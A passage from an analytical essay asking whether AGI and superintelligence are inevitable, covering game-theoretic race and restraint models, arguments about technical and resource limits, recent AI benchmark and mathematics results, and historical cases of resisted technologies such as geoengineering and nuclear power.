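However, this helps only if the shared judgment favours restraint. With p = 0.2, the chance that someone builds it is 80% even when everyone moves together. That value of p is probably closer to the present situation, since the leading companies are trying to build AGI. So Borretti's point that only about two firms can push the frontier doesn't show that those firms will hold back. The small number of firms matters more for rules imposed from outside, because a rule that binds every able firm replaces N decisions with one. Borretti notes that there was once a stronger case for the inevitability of nuclear proliferation, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb.

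The arithmetic can also make restraint by treaty less likely. If a treaty needs ten states to ratify it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten ratify is about 35%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one state can block an action that all the others support.

### How long a barrier lasts

A barrier to building AGI has to hold every year. Let λ be the yearly rate at which somebody builds AGI, given that nobody has done so yet. If λ is constant, the chance that nobody has built it after T years is e^(−λT). Over 50 years, this chance is 8% for a weaker barrier with λ = 5% and 78% for a stronger one with λ = 0.5%. Given unlimited time, both barriers almost certainly fail, but AGI within 50 years is likely with the weaker barrier and unlikely with the stronger one. The weaker barrier has even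 odds of lasting 14 years, and the stronger one has even odds of lasting 139 years.

Bostrom's standard, a ban that nobody anywhere evades, means λ = 0. Barriers like Nielsen's house locks only lower λ, but that still makes the AI less likely to be built within any fixed period. If each of N actors independently has a yearly rate of 0.5%, λ is N times 0.5%, so going from one actor to ten raises it from 0.5% to 5%, the rate for the weaker barrier.

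In practice λ would change over time. Suppose it starts at 5% a year and halves every twenty years because monitoring improves. The yearly rates then add up to about 1.44 over all future time, and the chance that nobody ever builds AGI is e^(−1.44), or 24%. So "given enough time, it will happen" assumes that the yearly rate doesn't shrink too quickly. If λ instead starts at 0.5% and doubles every ten years, the barrier has only an 11% chance of lasting fifty years, slightly better than the 8% chance at a constant rate of 5%.

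### Falling costs

The main reason to expect λ to rise is that AI gets cheaper to build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the method stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 6^3, or about 5 × 10^23, after three years.

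The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, based on 231 language models, that the required compute halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, the same result would need about 5 × 10^24 operations after three years, ten times as many.

Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt it. Over ten years, better methods may have brought only a twentyfold gain at about 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Because 10^16 is tiny compared with 10^23, the finding doesn't show how far off the sixfold figure is for serious projects. But it suggests that smaller developers benefit less than a simple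 extrapolation implies.

Reducing the compute needed for training raises N, though nobody has measured by how much. If a 200-fold reduction raised the number of actors able to build the AI from five to fifty, the chance that at least one of them builds it would rise from 41% to 99.5% with p = 0.9, and from 5% to 39% with p = 0.99. Any legal limit on training compute would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement to keep covering the same capability.

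This reasoning works best for a capability that somebody has already reached. Nielsen observes that tiny teams can often match such a capability a few years later. If a ban stopped the large projects before any of them produced AGI, small developers would have no AGI to copy, and methods might improve more slowly without the experiments that large projects pay for. The sixfold figure comes from a period when nobody was restricting such projects, so it is probably too high for a world with an effective ban, but progress would still be unlikely to stop altogether.

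### A race to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what competition does to safety. In their model:

- n teams compete to build the first AI.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
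- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

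They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

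More teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely. However, extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

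This model is about whether the AI is safe when it arrives. Each team can choose how careful to be but can't choose to stay out of the race, so some team builds the AI whatever values the variables take. The model therefore assumes that a race can't be stopped, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that claim.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A model can show whether anyone would stop only if stopping is an option in it. The usual version has two states, each of which either restrains itself or races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, describes "if we don't build it, then they will" as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but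 either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to cooperate if the other will. The table below shows payoffs for both games, with State A's first. The stag hunt numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma numbers are illustrative.

| State A | State B | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
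| Restrains | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 by racing whatever B does, so promises alone achieve nothing. In the stag hunt, A's choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), which equals 1 + q. Restraint is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would need to be above 50%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification of a treaty could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

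They argue that the stag hunt is the better description because the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. A system able to overpower a superpower's military would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and the race would have left the developer little time to prevent that. If control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in their country, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend. A state that accepted this reasoning would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

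The argument succeeds against the people it addresses, but it is narrower than the inevitability claim because it concerns only a sudden military advantage from superintelligence. AGI that spread gradually through an economy would not fit its assumptions, and Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail. The third danger also deters only leaders who don't want unchecked power at home.

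Even a state that fears losing control may race if it distrusts its rival enough. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. An inspection system that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision without changing anyone's values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing, by contrast, makes opponents more likely to race too.

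### How bad a disaster has to be

Borretti's hope of cooperation with China depends on both governments seeing superintelligence as a catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how catastrophic it would have to look. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has no such risk but falls behind in speed. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If any state loses control, every state suffers a loss of C.

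Take two equally capable states, let the winner take everything (W = 1), and set technological uncertainty at the low value they use for states that are well informed. Their formulas then give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

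A government that considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good would pause even if the other state raced. Greater uncertainty about who would win lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead and C is 2, the leader pauses even when the other state races, but the state behind races even when the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

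*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that when the winner's advantage is large enough, players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The two results are compatible. In the example above, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins about 18% of the time, so its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This reduction is the only reason to pause alone, and because it is small, C has to be very large to justify the pause. If the racing state were sure to win, the chance would be 15% either way, and no value of C would make a lone pause worthwhile. An agreement could still help, because two states that pause together avoid the risk.

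The model of Roussel and colleagues also favors a moratorium more than it first appears to, because when both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, with its superintelligence under control. All a state loses by pausing is speed relative to its rival. A government that thought control might never be possible would have to choose between racing and giving up superintelligence, and the model doesn't include that choice.

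### Firms that can watch each other

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop permanently. Progress at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

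If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends. They stop, at the latest, when the rate of disaster equals the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profit if its rival stood still. For example, if progress would add 20% a year, the firms may continue at a yearly risk of 10% but not at 20%. Either can safely stop then because the other will see it and stop too. But if each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm also strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends that way.

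Information is helpful here because a firm that learns its rival has stopped can stop as well. It is harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where learning that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners. Ideally, a treaty's inspectors would report whether a firm has stopped without revealing how close it is, although that may be difficult in practice.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement. In their model, safety improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the firms get ahead of safety,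 disaster occurs at rate h, which is constant in the simplest case.

When h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slower pace. When it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the risk is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint. Hidden internal models make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

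Firms that keep pace with safety still make progress. At g = 0.5, firms that start level with safety take twenty years to make the progress that a race would have made in ten. This kind of cooperation can falsify a prediction that AGI will come within ten years, but not a prediction that it will come eventually.

### Which assumptions produce inevitability

These models can yield near certainty if they assume many independent actors, allow unlimited time with a yearly rate that doesn't fall, give every state the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, or leave out the option to stop. Each assumption is a claim about the world that can't be verified mathematically. A small change to a model can greatly change its result. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of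 the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The number of players may be the assumption that matters most over time, because falling costs add players to the stag hunt too. Suppose that restraint pays off only if everyone joins, and that each state thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of holding back. With two states, the chance that all the others hold back (q) is 90%. With ten states it is 39%, which is enough to justify restraint if mutual restraint is worth 10 but not if it is worth 3. With twenty-five states it is 8%, and racing is better in both cases. An agreement that is stable between two governments could therefore fail later even if their goals stay the same, unless they also keep the number of actors able to race small.

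Governments' actual preferences are harder to establish. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of C are rising, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is some evidence that concern has spread. But a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up, and a poll of citizens doesn't measure what a head of state would trade for a lead over a rival. Nobody has measured C for the people who would make the decision, and in the example with two equal states, raising C from 1 to 10 is enough to move a state from racing to pausing alone.

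## Arguments that technical limits will prevent it

If AGI is impossible, people may still build whatever they can, but it wouldn't follow that AGI is coming. A sceptic about feasibility can accept everything that Bostrom, Dafoe and the founders of Mechanize say about motives and barriers and still think that AGI won't be built, with or without a treaty against it.

Some sceptics hold that no machine could ever have general intelligence. Others think one could, but that nobody could find the right program in a realistic time, or that developers will run short of chips, electricity or data. A permanent limit would refute even the claim that such AI will be built eventually, whereas a slowdown would cast doubt only on the claim that it will be built by a particular date.

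In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they involve. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no ordinary computer can reproduce human thought. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments, including some that seem to be about what a model could ever represent, are really about whether it could learn a skill from a feasible amount of data.

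### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give a proof for an argument of this kind. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build an AI from examples of what people do. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and ask whether Dr. Ingenia could find it. By AGI they mean human-like or human-level cognition, which is not quite the same as the ability to do most intellectual work. They define the problem, AI-by-Learning, as follows:

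- Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. It takes up to n bits to describe a situation.
- Dr. Ingenia must find a program no longer than K bits.
- In a new situation, the program must choose something a person might do, and it must manage this more often than random choice would, by a margin ε(n).
- The search only has to succeed with probability δ(n).

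Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might choose any of 10 of them in each situation, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time could be good enough.

The proof compares this with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The argument then runs:

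1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so Perfect-vs-Chance has a fast solution. But it has none, so M can't exist.

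The last step assumes that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, even by computers that make random choices and occasional mistakes. Most computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources Dr. Ingenia needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They expect any AI built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations.

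The mistake is in the second step. M only had to learn human behaviour, but the proof allows its examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could work on human behaviour and fail on these other sources. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The other sources include hash functions, which cryptographers design so that nobody can find a pattern in the output. The same proof would show that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012.

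Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst cases. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and some of these may be impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that the data could include the intermediate steps, or even code for the algorithm, and learning might then be easy. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and allow for learning methods that suit a particular kind of data, as convolutional networks suit images. Guerzhoy leaves open whether the proof can be repaired, and does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable.

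The objection succeeds, and the performance of language models is another reason to doubt the conclusion. A model that picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments would correctly guess the next fragment in a person's writing about once in 100,000 tries, and current models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, because their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with n. But the theorem doesn't establish a value of n beyond which success is impossible.

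They also say that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must prove that a workable method will find it. This is too much to ask of a forecast, since the Wright brothers had no proof that they would fly, but it is fair to ask of someone who claims certainty. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has such a proof.

Guerzhoy also uses evolution as evidence in the 2026 paper. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or supposedly hard problems are easier than most computer scientists think. This is a good argument that general intelligence is possible in principle. It is weaker evidence about the time and resources needed to build it, because evolution took billions of years and involved a whole planet of organisms.

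### Systems that never repeat themselves

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, makes the more ambitious argument that AGI is impossible at any cost. The argument depends on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. A gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability is not ergodic. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

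Landgrebe and Smith say that human minds and their surroundings are not ergodic, so the future never resembles the past closely enough for the usual guarantees in machine learning to hold. Those guarantees assume that the data a model receives in use have the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that excellent results in training therefore do not guarantee good performance in use, and that no program can have general intelligence.

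This conclusion doesn't follow, because a method without a guarantee can still work. People also learn from a limited past and cope with a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and as materialists they believe at least one kind of physical system can do it. They answer that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain, with its roughly 10^26 interacting particles. That is probably true, but it matters only if engineers have to copy a brain particle by particle, and they built aeroplanes without copying birds.

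### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that it will then improve itself faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but has grown a thousandfold by month 17.9 and increases without limit as month 18 approaches. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth in a similar way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

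Thorstad expects AI research to slow as well, partly because researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, so chip makers had to hugely increase their research effort to keep Moore's law going. Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of it without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

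Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. This argument is weaker than it sounds, at least for games, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives expected odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

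How much diminishing returns matter depends on where they begin. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom the essayist Gwern quotes, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If so, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But that calculation leaves out the fact that the team built something more intelligent than itself. If a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, the same square law implies that this AI could build one of 2√2, or about 2.8, in the same time. The next would reach about 3.4, and intelligence would level off near 4, which is not an explosion but is still four times the team's intelligence.

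Thorstad therefore makes a strong case against an intelligence explosion within days or months, and it lowers the odds of superintelligence arriving soon. But it gives little reason to doubt that steady progress will lead to AGI. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for four decades despite falling research productivity, because it had the money for the extra research. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. That is too slow for an explosion, but most people would still find it alarmingly fast.

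### Chips, electricity and data

Developers are increasing their computing power at a rate that can't last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and any further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant.

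The largest sites have grown faster, with the record for a single data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and twice that by February 2025. The largest operating site in September 2026 was Colossus 2, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026).

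Electricity supply gives a rough idea of how long AI computing can keep growing this fast. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The world generates about 3,400 gigawatts on average. If total AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, AI would use all of the world's electricity within six to seven years. If the energy per operation halved every two years, it would take about ten years, and growth will have to slow well before that point.

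Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need savings, lenders or investors to cover the difference. If investors lost confidence, construction would slow even with plenty of chips and power, so this is a limit on the willingness to fund AI more than on the technical ability to build it.

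In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from the physical reality of computation, but these figures support a much weaker conclusion than the title. They imply slower growth in computing power, which would prevent AGI only if AGI needs far more of it than the world can supply. Nobody has shown that it does, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows general intelligence on very little power, even if nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient.

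A shortage of data could be harder to overcome. People have written a limited amount of text, and van Rooij and colleagues see the shortage of good training data as consistent with their theorem. For tasks that a computer can mark, developers can partly solve the problem by having a model attempt many problems and training it further on the attempts that pass. This works for formal proofs and much of programming, but far less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a lot of practical skill is unconscious and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. This claim is too strong, since cameras and sensors can record what people do even when they can't explain it.

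### What AI could do by late 2026

Landgrebe and Smith have good reason to distrust some benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible. But they predict that tests whose material is continually renewed and kept out of training will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data.

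Recent results count against that prediction. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that, at launch, humans could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, still far more than a system that can't handle anything new would score.

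Open problems in mathematics are an even better test, because no training data can contain a proof that nobody has found. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November it released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

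Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is the kind of system they expect computers to handle. But they would then be giving up the claim about unfamiliar material, leaving only the claim about open-ended environments.

Everyday research lies between the two. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages don't describe all research at OpenAI. If researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the doubling understates the progress.

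AI does worse where nobody can quickly check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five points, so the results can't show that models are getting worse, but they give no sign of the rapid progress seen in mathematics.

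### Feasibility of AGI and of superintelligence

AGI is very likely feasible, and a probability above 0.9 that people can eventually build it seems reasonable. The arguments that it is impossible fail on their own terms, brains show that physics allows general intelligence, and AI already does a substantial share of some skilled work. The case for any particular date is weaker, because AGI must do most intellectual work, and much of that work consists of judgments that developers don't yet know how to train AI to make well. If AI continues to do worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, it could keep producing famous proofs for years without becoming AGI.

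Superintelligence is less certain. AI has already solved some mathematical problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades, so human ability is clearly not a ceiling in those parts of mathematics. It is unlikely to be a ceiling in every other field, because skull size and the energy supply of a hunter-gatherer limited the evolution of the brain, and neither limits a data centre. But a superintelligence would have to be far better than the best humans in nearly every field, and current systems are still worse than them at judging research proposals. Some fields may also leave little room for improvement, for example because the outcome depends on chance or because experiments take years regardless of the experimenter's intelligence. The evidence suggests that superintelligence is likely at some point, but less likely within a decade.

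## Technologies that were refused, delayed or given up

If AGI is feasible, the inevitability claim then depends on whether people can refrain from building what they are able to build. The main evidence comes from earlier technologies, and the useful cases are those of restraint, in which somebody decided not to develop or deploy a technology they could have pursued.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases and eleven that are only plausible, including fracking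 and airships. Because the researchers went looking for refusals, the list can show that people sometimes resist large temptations, but not how often.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

Geoengineering has the highest estimated value of the three. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would have direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting in its own interest would gain far less, about $10 billion a year, but would still benefit overall.

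No country has tried geoengineering, and resistance to it begins at the research stage. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. The chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and funding agencies seem to follow their advice. Environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they can, persuade governments and advisory committees to stop particular experiments. Without outdoor tests, governments are unwilling to deploy the method.

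The restraint on solar geoengineering may not last. Its benefits grow as the planet warms, so the temptation to use it will probably grow too. An opinion piece from CleanTechnica (2026) warns that further research would mostly help private companies such as Stardust, which face little regulation, to deploy the technology for profit. A taboo enforced through grants and academic reputation has less effect on a company with its own investors.

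Italy and Germany decided to give up nuclear power, while France still makes about 70% of its electricity in reactors. The French government announced the plan for this in the 1970s, without public or parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan for new ones. Germany decided that year to close its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths, while saving $0.2 billion by avoiding waste and accident risk.

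The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun after 1978, American utilities had finished or nearly finished only two by 2023, both in Georgia. AI Impacts estimates the losses by supposing that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, moved from coal to cheaper nuclear power. At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, the switch would save $16 billion a year, plus about 20,000 lives otherwise lost to air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and the lives saved about 2,000.

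Even long-standing restraints on a technology can weaken when demand for it is strong enough. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) says that AI companies hope to get another 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028, and that the push to supply them is undermining nuclear regulation.

The third case is the delay of vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Such a trial gives an answer in about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but the only such trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that using challenge trials to bring vaccines forward by two months would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. It reached these figures by spreading the pandemic's losses evenly over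 25 months. Comparing deaths before and after vaccines became available gives an estimate of only about 20,000 lives for the same two months, although AI Impacts thinks both estimates are too low.

The delay came from ethics boards, which have to approve challenge trials. Board members get more blame for approving a harmful trial than credit for approving a valuable one, so caution is usually safer for them. About 30 challenge trials still begin each year, some 2% of all infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice, and the number is rising.

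These sums overstate the temptation, because the people who could have used the technology would not have received most of the benefit. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance. The value at stake ran to trillions of dollars, but the temptation facing any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion. AI Impacts' case study of the vaccine makers says Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by finishing two months earlier, but the later essay says this is doubtful because demand was not changing that quickly. AI companies, by contrast, expect to sell what they build, so the trillion-dollar precedents are weaker evidence about them than they look.

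### What governments abandoned

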